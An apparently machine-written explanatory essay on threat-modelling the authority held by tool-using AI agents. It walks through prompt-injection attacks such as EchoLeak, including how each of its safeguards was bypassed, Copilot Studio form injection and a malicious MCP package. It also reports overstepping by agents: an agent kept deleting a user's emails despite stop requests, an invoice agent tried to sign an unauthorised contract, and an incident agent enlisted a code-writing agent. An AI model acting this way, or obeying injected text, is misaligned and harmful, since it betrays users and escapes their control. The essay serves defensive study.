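# Threat-modelling the authority an AI agent holds

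## What an AI agent's authority is and why it needs a threat model

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can change things outside the conversation. It can edit a file, move money or send an email if someone has given it the credentials. To threat-model the agent's authority, a security analyst assumes that the agent will at some point request a harmful action, whether because an attacker deceived it or because it made a mistake. The analyst then works out what would follow and how much of it the surrounding software could prevent, interrupt or reverse.

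Most of the ideas are old. Operating-system researchers in the 1970s and 1980s already dealt with programs that held rights on other people's behalf and misused them. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents obtain and use their rights, and they acknowledge that none of the security principles they apply is new. These principles now have to be applied in a new setting, to a program that plans probabilistically, chooses its tools as it runs and takes some of its direction from text written by strangers. Researchers have been slow to study that whole arrangement. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that most work still focused on the risks of the language model itself, which is only one component of an agent.

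### The agent loop

A language model can act only by producing text. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, "The model never runs anything on its own." Separate software, called the harness, supplies the model's context (all the text the model receives before it produces its next output), runs the tools and may enforce limits. One pass through the loop between the model and the harness has four steps.

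1. The harness assembles the context from the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model produces either a final answer or an action request, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the tool, using credentials that need never appear in the context.
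4. The harness adds the tool's result to the context and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of another request, which can take hundreds of rounds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a short run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions the user keeps on file, and the name of the current folder, followed by the user's request. The model's first action request is a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again.

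From then on, whatever the README's author wrote sits in the same prompt as the user's request. Codex labels its messages with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but these labels influence the model without guaranteeing that it follows them. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. A model can therefore treat text as an instruction even though its author has no right to instruct it, which is called prompt injection. His example is a job application with a hidden line telling the screening model to approve the candidate for interview.

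Between steps 2 and 3, the action request is still only text, so the harness can check it, hold it for a person to review or refuse it. This check matters a great deal for security, but developers have to build it themselves. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents a ready-made loop that runs tools whenever the model calls them, and it directs developers who want human approval or conditional execution to write the loop by hand. With some tools, developers can't check the request before it runs. Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, for example, and the search has usually finished before the developer's software sees the request.

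A limit on one tool also doesn't restrict the agent's other tools. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, but Bolin notes that it covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits, so an agent described as sandboxed may still have tools that run outside the sandbox.

### What a threat model contains

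A threat model is an organised account of how a system could be harmed. It lists the assets to protect, the adversaries and what they can do, the entry points for their input, the assumptions the designers rely on, and the boundaries where the system checks what crosses. NIST, the US standards institute, built a threat-modelling exercise for genomic data around four questions: what are we working on, what could go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? A threat model also has to leave some attacks out. According to *The Internet Threat Model*, a section of the book *SSL and TLS*, designers who never decide which attacks to ignore usually get stuck trying to counter every possible one.

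Much depends on a threat model's assumptions, as the internet's own model shows. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, set out that model in 2003. Arkko and Farrell (2020) recount in *Internet Threat Model Evolution* that it assumes the computers at both ends of an exchange have not been compromised, while the attacker controls the channel between them. Encryption is the natural defence under those assumptions. In the same guidance, the task force acknowledges that protecting an exchange is extraordinarily difficult when an attacker has compromised one end, although designers can still limit the damage.

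With an agent, the first assumption can fail without anyone breaking into a computer. The model sits inside the end system, and an attacker can try to influence it by writing a document and waiting for the harness to load it. The analysis therefore treats the model's output as if it came from outside, and draws a boundary between the model and everything that acts on its requests. Surapani and colleagues also hold that the model that plans the work is not an inherently trusted decision-maker, and that something else must evaluate each action it proposes.

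A rule in the prompt therefore doesn't count as a boundary, because it works only if the model follows it. An independent boundary is a limit that other software enforces, whatever the model outputs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that a developer asks to fix a bug. Text in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may well try to do both. If the repository's policy blocks both changes, and the agent's credentials let it propose code but not merge it, the attempt wastes some time but the harm doesn't reach production. OpenAI describes the distinction between an attempted action and its completed impact as the whole purpose of the threat model.

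A threat can also arise without an adversary. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoices aren't delayed. The vendor is on the approved list, the amount is within the limit, and every component permits the payment, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract. A threat model that covered only hostile text would have missed this.

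The analysis adopts a rule of treating the model's output as untrusted. This doesn't imply any estimate of how often models misbehave, just as a bank can require two signatures without suspecting its cashiers.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the central problem and illustrated it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system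 let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Tymshare had lent the compiler its authority for one purpose, writing statistics for the company. The compiler used that authority for a user who had no right to touch the billing file. This makes the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that is induced to use its privileges by someone who lacks them. It held rights from both the company and whoever ran it, and it had no way to indicate which set a given request drew on. The result is the same whether or not the user meant harm.

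Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence, and discovering the problem would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile, the rules for opening files kept growing, until stating them in full took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

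His remedy was the capability. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may have access to the object it names. Tymshare would give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it to hand over, so the trick could not start. A file name alone identifies a file but gives no right to it, so the compiler had to get that right from somewhere else.

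The parallel with agents is close, but David C points out that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because its confusion comes from the way it processes text, and no known fix removes it. Hardy's fix also depends on the deputy being ordinary software, in which a programmer decides once, in fixed code, that statistics go with one ticket and debugging output with the other. If a model makes that choice each time from a context that strangers helped to write, it can pair the wrong ticket with the wrong purpose. Tickets still help by limiting what the model can get wrong, but another program has to decide which ones the model may use for which request.

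### Three principles from 1975

Hardy's field already had design principles when he wrote. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, sets out eight principles for computers that several people share, and three of them recur throughout the work on agents.

Least privilege means that a program gets only the rights its task needs. The paper's example is the military rule of "need-to-know", under which people see only the information their duties require. An earlier airline example, which the paper uses to show that users should not all have the same authority, also fits the principle. A reservation clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but cannot print the full passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the request has to go to a manager. The principle's main benefit is to limit the damage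 from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the right. Agents make the principle harder to apply, because people deploy them for tasks whose steps nobody has listed in advance.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The paper infers that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. Many agents fall short on both counts. The harness presents the same credential whether a request came from the user or from text in a web page, and a credential issued at the start of a session is treated as approval for every later request. Surapani and colleagues therefore take the individual tool call as their unit of analysis. They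 point out that the model that chooses the action, the user who set the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four separate parties.

Under the third principle, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The reason is that wrongly refused access is noticed sooner than wrongly allowed access. Someone who hasn't been given a right they need will complain within the day, but if an administrator forgets to forbid something, everything appears to work and the gap can stay open for years. An agent whose tool runs any command not on a banned list has this kind of gap, and nobody will notice it in normal use.

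A secure system is meant to prevent all unauthorised use, but Saltzer and Schroeder observe that this is hard to prove because the proof would have to anticipate every possible threat. No complete method existed for building large systems without flaws, so they offer their principles as lessons from experience.

### Permission and authority

The principle of least privilege doesn't specify exactly what to minimise, because "privilege" can mean either permission or authority. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on capability systems by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes the two. A permission is a right to perform an operation directly. Authority is everything a program can cause, either directly or through other programs that act on its output. Suppose Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice may send messages to Bob. If Alice copies the file's text into her messages, Bob has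 authority to read the file without permission, even though no one has broken the system's rules.

A program's design can greatly change how much authority it needs, as two Unix commands for copying a file show. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The names could refer to any file the user can open, so the program needs the user's full authority over files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The result is the same, but this program needs access to only those two files. Today's systems still run it with the user's full authority, and Miller and Shapiro regard that excess as the fault to correct.

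An analyst can calculate limits on authority without knowing how each program will behave. The cautious method assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow, and follows every chain of permitted interactions. If no chain connects Bob to the file, he has no authority over it, but a chain shows only that he might. Analysts can set a tighter limit when they know how some of the code behaves. For example, if Alice's code forwards only the file's length, Bob can learn only the length. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined these informal notions precisely in a small model programming language. For an agent, the method suggests that the analyst should not rely on the language model to behave well, but may rely on fixed code, such as a payment service that rejects any refund above a set sum.

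A case at Anthropic shows why a list of permissions is not enough. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but it had no access to code. Before approving it, Clinton's team judged that the worst plausible outcome was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a locked-down channel. In November 2025 the team replaced the underlying model with a newer one and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent then found the cause of a fault and, before any human was present, used Slack to ask a second agent, which could write code, to fix it. The second agent wrote the fix, and a person reviewed it before it went live.

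Clinton describes this as an expansion of what the agent could affect. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, neither the agent's permissions nor the cautious limit on its authority changed. The path through Slack already existed, but the older model had never used it. The case also weakens Clinton's advice that an agent that reads no untrusted content carries almost no risk specific to agents. His team had rated this agent's untrusted content as "none", yet the agent still produced an effect the team had not foreseen in its review. The effect was benign, and the human review of code changes still worked. This is one company's account of one event, but the mechanism requires only two agents and a shared channel.

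### A support agent for an online shop

As a hypothetical example, an online shop runs an agent that answers customers. When a ticket arrives, the harness starts the loop with no employee watching and runs each action request as soon as the model produces it. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | Arguments | Credential the harness uses | What that credential permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Ticket number | Help-desk token | Reading every customer's tickets |
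| Search documents | Search terms | Document-store key | Reading all product documents |
| Look up order | Order number | Order-database account | Reading every customer's name, address and purchases |
| Issue refund | Order number, amount | Payment-provider key | Refunding any order the shop has taken |
| Send email | Recipient, subject, text | Support mailbox account | Writing to any address in the shop's name |

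Many people write the text in the agent's context. The shop's developers write the standing instructions and the tool descriptions. Anyone who can fill in a web form can write a ticket. Employees write some of the product documents and suppliers write others. Even the order database contains text from strangers, because customers type their own delivery notes. Surapani and colleagues point out that the same system can be both something an agent acts on and a source of text that steers the agent.

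The shop and each of its customers are principals, meaning parties whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit. Customers may see only their own orders, but the agent's database account can read everyone's. Suppose someone submits a ticket asking for the delivery address on order 4471, which belongs to another customer, and the model looks up the address and emails it to the person who asked. As with Hardy's compiler, the agent has misused authority it was lent for another purpose. The shop lent it that authority to help customers with their own purchases, and the agent used it for someone who had no right to the record. Like the file name in Hardy's case, the order number identifies a record but doesn't prove that the person supplying it may see that record.

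The agent's authority also extends beyond what the table lists. It has no permission to dispatch goods or pay suppliers, but it can write to the warehouse or the accounts department from the shop's support address, and an employee who trusts that address may do either at the agent's request.

The shop can ask two questions about this agent. The first is how likely the model is to obey a malicious ticket. The answer changes with the model version and the wording of the ticket, and testers can estimate it only for the attacks they try. Clinton reports that newer models resist prompt injection better, but that some attacks still succeed. The second question is what can happen if the model does obey. The answer depends on the agent's credentials, the tool arguments and the code around the model, so the shop can work it out by inspection before any tickets arrive, and it stays valid when a new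 model replaces the old one. It also covers mistakes made without an attack, such as refunding the wrong order after misreading a number.

The second question is also inadequate on its own, because it makes every useful agent look alarming. Any support agent that can issue refunds can issue wrong ones. The shop still needs the first question to judge how often such losses will happen. David C nevertheless makes the second question central to design. He advises developers to rate the impact of prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. If a business cannot tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards, he suggests that the job may be a poor fit for a language model. By that measure, a single ticket to the shop's agent could trigger refunds on every order the payment key covers and send any customer's address to a stranger, because nothing outside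 the model checks who owns an order.

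## Four ways an agent comes to request a harmful action

The shop's support agent might refund the wrong order because a supplier's product document contains hidden instructions, a customer writes a misleading ticket, someone tampers with the refund tool, or the shop's own returns policy is a year out of date. These four routes differ in who controls the faulty input and in how much right that party had to direct the agent. Someone whose document the agent happens to read has no such right. A customer may ask for some things but not others, and the shop trusts a tool's maker for one job. The shop has every right to direct the agent, but its instructions can still be wrong.

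### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and role labels are only more tokens in that sequence. By contrast, when older software looks up a customer by name, its developer can fix the database command in advance and pass the name separately. A name that contains a command then does no harm, because the database only compares it with other names. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, developers have no comparable defence for prompts. Natural language has no fixed structure that a program could check hostile text against.

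Ordinary office writing is full of instructions. "Send me the latest figures by Friday" is an order when a manager writes it to a colleague, but it is data when an assistant summarises that colleague's inbox. Whether the assistant should act on an instruction depends on who wrote it, to whom and with what right. The assistant can't verify any of this from the text alone, because the author can claim anything. The source of each passage is available to the harness that fetched it, but an action request doesn't show which passage led to it.

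Reddy and Gujral recount that in 2022 Perez and Ribeiro distinguished attacks meant to make the model carry out the attacker's task from those meant to make it disclose its hidden instructions. A year later Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text in a web page could make a chatbot override its own rules. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never converses with the model. It matters a great deal for agents because much of their work is handling other people's text.

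Reddy and Gujral propose wrapping outside text in markers and instructing the model never to follow commands found between them. This isn't the hard separation they present it as, because the markers and the instruction are themselves text in the same sequence. The markers may well reduce how often the model follows such commands, which would need to be measured, but they can't guarantee that it never will.

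An agent can treat a stranger's sentence as an order, and it can also fail to follow its owner's instructions, because they have no protected place in the sequence. An order to wait for approval is one sentence among thousands. Other text can outweigh it, and the harness can drop it when the context grows too long.

### Untrusted documents: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. Before the model answers, the surrounding software searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and gives the model whatever looks relevant as context. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and the search can add that email to the context.

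The research group Aim Labs used this gap in an attack it named EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account of the attack, which had four steps.

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions. The employee need not open it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about some ordinary matter, and the search adds the email to the context along with internal material.
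3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer that includes an image. The image's web address contains confidential data from the context.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. The request for it carries the data to the outsider's server.

The outsider did not need to know what the employee had on file, because the email left the model to pick out the most sensitive item. The outsider also did not need to guess the employee's question, because the team wrote one long email covering many routine office subjects so that the search would match it to many questions.

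Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way, and the team found a path around each.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Stop emails that contain instructions to the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Strip links to outside sites from answers | The filter recognised one way of writing a link and missed another |
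| List of approved image sources | Stop the browser loading images from unknown sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents the answer used | The email asked the reader not to mention it |

The classifier's failure is the one most directly caused by mixing instructions and data. Ravia observes that a person could easily think the email's instructions were meant for its recipient, which makes such an email inherently hard to detect. The other failures are more conventional. Link filters and lists of approved sites are independent boundaries, but these two could be bypassed.

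Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own. An inventory of its tools would have shown that it could read a great deal, but not that it could send anything. Its only output was an answer on the employee's screen, but the browser acted on part of that answer and sent data to an outsider. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Copilot had the authority to send data out but not the permission. Text that another program will act on automatically is therefore in effect an action request, even if the harness treats it as a finished answer.

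The attack used the authority of the employee, since Copilot ran with that employee's access to mail and files. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, and calls the result an "LLM Scope Violation", in which untrusted text directs the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. This is the same problem as in Hardy's compiler example, with an email in place of the file name. The attack could disclose anything in the context, including the chat history and any document the search had retrieved. That is less than everything the employee could open, but it could include trade secrets.

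EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fully fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. The product was real, but Microsoft reported that no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, although both agree that the attacker needed no account and no action from the victim.

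The attack's novelty is open to dispute. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. He attributes them all to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Ravia answers that the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or were tightly restricted in what they could leak. Both can be right, because the ingredients were familiar but EchoLeak did not need the victim's help.

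Later demonstrations sent data out by other routes. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, an agent in ChatGPT that searches the web and, if the user connects it, a Gmail account. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent collect data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's browser, so the victim's company could not have seen it in its network records. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

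Copilot proved vulnerable again in June 2026, when Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that a single click on a link could make its enterprise search disclose emails, meeting details, files and one-time login codes. On 3 December the EchoLeak team, by then at the security company Cato Networks, published three more attacks that needed no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel, one year on. Each attack starts with an email. The data leaves through an image address in one, a link to a saved file in another, and code that Copilot runs in the third, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). That code got past a documented block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the three vulnerabilities between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks.

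*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato's researchers concluded "too little progress has been made". Cato has an interest in saying so because it sells protection against such attacks. But Microsoft accepted and patched all three flaws, and the attack got in the same way as in 2025. Microsoft's earlier fix had blocked one route for taking data out but left outside email in the same context as internal files.

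The claim that nobody exploited these flaws is also better supported for some attacks than for others. In EchoLeak, the stolen data passed through a service that Microsoft ran, so Microsoft could look for victims. In a case like ShadowLeak, a victim's company would have little to search, so the absence of reported victims is weaker evidence that there were none.

### Customer messages: the Copilot Studio flaw

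A business agent's job includes acting on what outsiders write, whereas Copilot was never meant to take direction from the email in EchoLeak. A ticket asking the shop for a refund should lead to one if the customer is entitled to it, so the shop can't forbid outside text from influencing the agent's actions. It has to distinguish requests this customer may make from those they may not, and both arrive in the same message.

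Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build such agents without writing code. On 24 November 2025, the security company Capsule Security found that text typed into a form open to the public could take over an agent built with it. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) explains that Copilot Studio joined the submitted text to the agent's standing instructions, and the text overrode them. The agent then read customer records from the business's tables in SharePoint Lists and emailed them to the attacker through its Outlook connection.

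The agent used only the connections its builder had given it, to the customer list and to Outlook, and both worked as intended. It acted with the business's authority, granted so that it could handle enquiries, but the person filling in the form had no right to see other customers' records. EchoLeak's attackers had to find an unintended way to send data out through a browser, whereas here the business had already given the agent a way to send it through Outlook.

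This too was a demonstration. Microsoft deployed a patch on 15 January 2026 and published the flaw a week later as CVE-2026-21520. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory data, credits Capsule with the discovery and lists the flaw as not exploited. The press reported the details in April under the headline *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. The headline's second sentence describes Capsule's test and doesn't show that the patch failed.

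The official record is of little use for learning from the case. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 7.5. Its one-sentence description says that an attacker without an account could view sensitive information over a network, but it doesn't mention the form, the prompt or the outgoing email. The entry classifies the flaw as command injection, a category that long predates language models and covers programs that pass outside text to something that executes commands. The flaw does resemble command injection, but the usual fix, keeping outside text separate from the command, doesn't work for prompts.

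An earlier attack on the same product had a similar result. Zenity Labs, another security research group, built a copy of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had promoted as a flagship example from the consultancy McKinsey. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), the replica replied to a single email with customer data from Salesforce, a system companies use to keep sales records. The article's author instinctively distrusts security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but calls this one sobering. The test revealed a weakness in the agent's design, but it didn't expose any McKinsey client's data because Zenity attacked a replica.

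Microsoft rated Zenity's finding critical and fixed it within two months. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the original attack text stopped working, and that tests suggested the fix was mainly a classifier that recognised such text. A classifier doesn't change the agent's connections, so it helps only against wording it catches. Capsule's attack entered through a form instead of an email, but it also put customer records in an outgoing message.

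An attacker can also make the request to the agent directly. In December 2025 the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and used plain requests to get it to disclose several customers' records, including credit-card details. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* confirms that the records were dummy data. Tenable also got the agent to change the price of a trip to $0.

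The free trip shows how closely a harmful request can resemble a legitimate one. A travel agency's customer may properly ask the agent to change a booking. The date and the price are in the same record, so an agent with a general right to edit bookings can change either. Tenable's agent had instructions that should have prevented the abuse, but they were in the prompt. A classifier that looks for hostile language might not help, because a request for a lower price need not sound hostile.

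Similar flaws affect other vendors' products. CSO Online reports that researchers found a form-based attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, at about the same time. The affected systems all combine a public form, a model, and a connection to customer data, and any company can build the same combination.

### Compromised integrations: postmark-mcp

Agents usually get their tools from other people. Many connect to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers the agent a set of tools and carries out its calls to them. A company can install one in minutes from npm, a public registry of software packages, and the package author's code then runs between the agent and the service.

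Postmark is a company that sends email for other businesses. In September 2025 someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let an agent send mail through Postmark. The security firm Koi discovered that one line of code added in version 1.0.16 sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address controlled by the package's developer. The rest of the code was copied from Postmark's own public project of the same name. Postmark said that it had no involvement, that it had never published its MCP server on npm, and that its own service remained secure.

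In this case the attacker put no text into the model's context. Suppose the shop's support agent had used this package. A customer asks about a delivery, and the model requests an email to that customer with a correct answer. Inspecting the request would show the right recipient, subject and text. The package then adds a hidden recipient and passes the message to Postmark, which accepts it because the credentials are valid. The package reports success to the harness, and neither the model nor an employee reading the conversation afterwards sees any sign of the extra recipient. The package sends the message with authority the shop gave it.

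Unlike EchoLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw, this was a real attack. The malicious version was publicly available, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, confirms that it stole email data by blind copy. The amount stolen is much less certain. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day by guessing that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, treating those as 300 organisations, and assuming 10 to 50 emails a day from each. Koi presents these numbers as guesswork. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because automated systems fetch new packages to copy or scan them.

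ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package was harmless for only two days, which qualifies Koi's emphasis on fifteen flawless versions and developers who had come to depend on the tool. Koi also warns of assistants copying mail to outsiders "for months", but the security database listed the package as malicious on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared. The email-security company Paubox counted 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. The case is therefore weak evidence that attackers patiently build up trust, and better evidence that a familiar name and an automatic update are enough.

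The developer deleted the package from the registry without explanation after Koi made contact. Installed copies remained on people's computers, and Koi warned that they would keep forwarding mail until users uninstalled them.

It is debatable how much of this was an agent problem, since a conventional program that used the same package would have leaked the same emails. Koi argues that an agent calls its tools hundreds of times a day with nobody watching, and that companies install such packages without the review they give to other suppliers. Those are reasons to expect more damage, but they don't make it a new kind of attack. Some packages have even less to do with agents. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a fake database connector, also named after MCP, that sent out details of the computer as soon as someone installed it, whether or not an agent ever ran.

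The phrase "compromised integration" covers three situations that leave different traces, and the shop's refund tool can illustrate them.

An integration can feed the agent false text. If an attacker controls the order-lookup service, the service can return a record stating that the shop owes a refund, and the model will request one. The harm is visible in the action request, since the refund goes to someone who should not have it. A tool's description can also carry hostile text, which reaches the model even if the agent never uses that tool, because the context includes every tool's description. The mechanism is the same as in EchoLeak, except that the text comes from a supplier the shop chose to trust.

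An integration can also change what a tool does, as postmark-mcp did. For example, the model might request a £20 refund to the right customer, and the tool might issue it but also send £200 elsewhere. The action request is correct, so better behaviour from the model would make no difference. Only someone who compares the requests with the payment provider's records, or who controls what the tool can do, has a chance of noticing.

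Finally, a thief can copy the payment key from the integration and send requests straight to the payment provider, bypassing the model, the harness and any check the harness performs. This is ordinary credential theft, and strictly the agent requests nothing. It still belongs in the threat model, because the shop created the key for the agent and the provider can't tell the thief's requests from the agent's. The loss depends on what the key permits and how soon the shop cancels it.

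### Faulty internal instructions: Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who was running it on a Mac mini at home. She had told it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, but when she connected her main inbox, it began deleting messages without asking.

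Yue gave a first-hand account in a post on the social network X, which Willison (2026) reproduces with a description of her screenshot. The screenshot shows the agent running one terminal command after another. A comment on one command described it as a "nuclear option" that would trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February except messages on a keep list. Yue sent messages from her phone to ask what was happening and to stop it, but the deletions continued. She wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini", where she ended the agent's processes by hand.

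The likely cause was routine context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the harness shortens the earlier part of the conversation to make room. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue's large inbox triggered compaction, which removed her instruction to wait but left the task in the context.

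Yue typed the instruction and her own software removed it; no outsider supplied any of the text that mattered. The commands used access to her mailbox that she had deliberately granted. Unlike any of the Copilot demonstrations, the incident caused a real person a loss, though a modest one.

Descriptions of the case differ on whether the agent disregarded the instruction to wait or no longer had it, which affects the remedy. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, attributes the deletion to an agent that "ignored her commands". If compaction had removed the instruction, the model was continuing a clean-up task without that instruction in its context. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully would not prevent that, because the failure happened before the model received its input. This explanation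 does not cover her later messages from the phone, which did reach the conversation.

Yue's posts and screenshot are stronger evidence that the deletion happened than of what caused it. According to Windows Central, the agent later wrote that it had violated her instructions, but that statement is poor evidence of the cause. A model generates such a statement from the text of the conversation, which by then included Yue's complaints, and it has no separate record of why it issued the earlier commands.

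Her weeks of testing, which many people would have considered prudent, gave good evidence of how the agent sorted email. But if the small inbox never filled the context, the test never triggered compaction, so it gave no evidence about whether her instruction would survive a long session like the one in which the agent failed.

A lost instruction is only one kind of internal fault. The shop could produce several others without any help from an attacker.

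- A developer writes a refund limit of £500 in the standing instructions when the shop had agreed on £50.
- The document store still holds last year's returns policy, and the agent grants refunds that the shop no longer offers.
- A manager asks the agent to "close out the old tickets". The manager means those from last year, and the agent closes everything older than a week.
- The instructions cover refunds and say nothing about replacements, so the agent promises a customer a new laptop.

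OpenAI's invoice agent is an example of the last of these. It tried to renew a contract so that invoices would not be late. Its instructions gave it a goal but left out a limit that any employee would have assumed.

A check on authorship would miss all of these faults. Provenance is the record of who wrote the information that influenced an action request. A request based on last year's policy has perfect provenance, because the shop wrote the policy, its own employee stored it, and nobody altered it. Defences against strangers' text would not have helped Yue either. A useful check for this route would establish whether the person in charge wants this particular action now, and the instructions in the context may be a poor guide to that.

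### What the receiving system sees

The four cases had different causes, but each ended with an ordinary-looking request to a system that had no reason to refuse it.

| Case | System that acted | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The employee's browser, then a Microsoft Teams service | A request for an image through an approved Microsoft address |
| Copilot Studio flaw | The business's Outlook connection | An email from an agent allowed to send email |
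| postmark-mcp | Postmark's sending service | An email with one more recipient, sent with valid credentials |
| Yue's inbox | Yue's mail service | Commands to trash messages, from software she had authorised |

Each request would have been proper in other circumstances. People add blind copies to emails and delete hundreds of old messages at once. The receiving system checked the only things it could, which were the request's form and whether its credential permitted the operation. It did not have access to the conversation, which in any case would not have revealed the extra line in postmark-mcp. Tymshare's operating system was in the same position when it received the compiler's request to write to the billing file.

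These systems can't recover the missing information from the request alone. The request to Outlook didn't show that the person behind the message was entitled to one customer's record at most, and the request to Yue's mail service didn't show that she had not yet said yes. Somebody has to supply such facts from outside the model, or limit what the credential permits so that those facts matter less.

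## What safer model behaviour can and cannot guarantee

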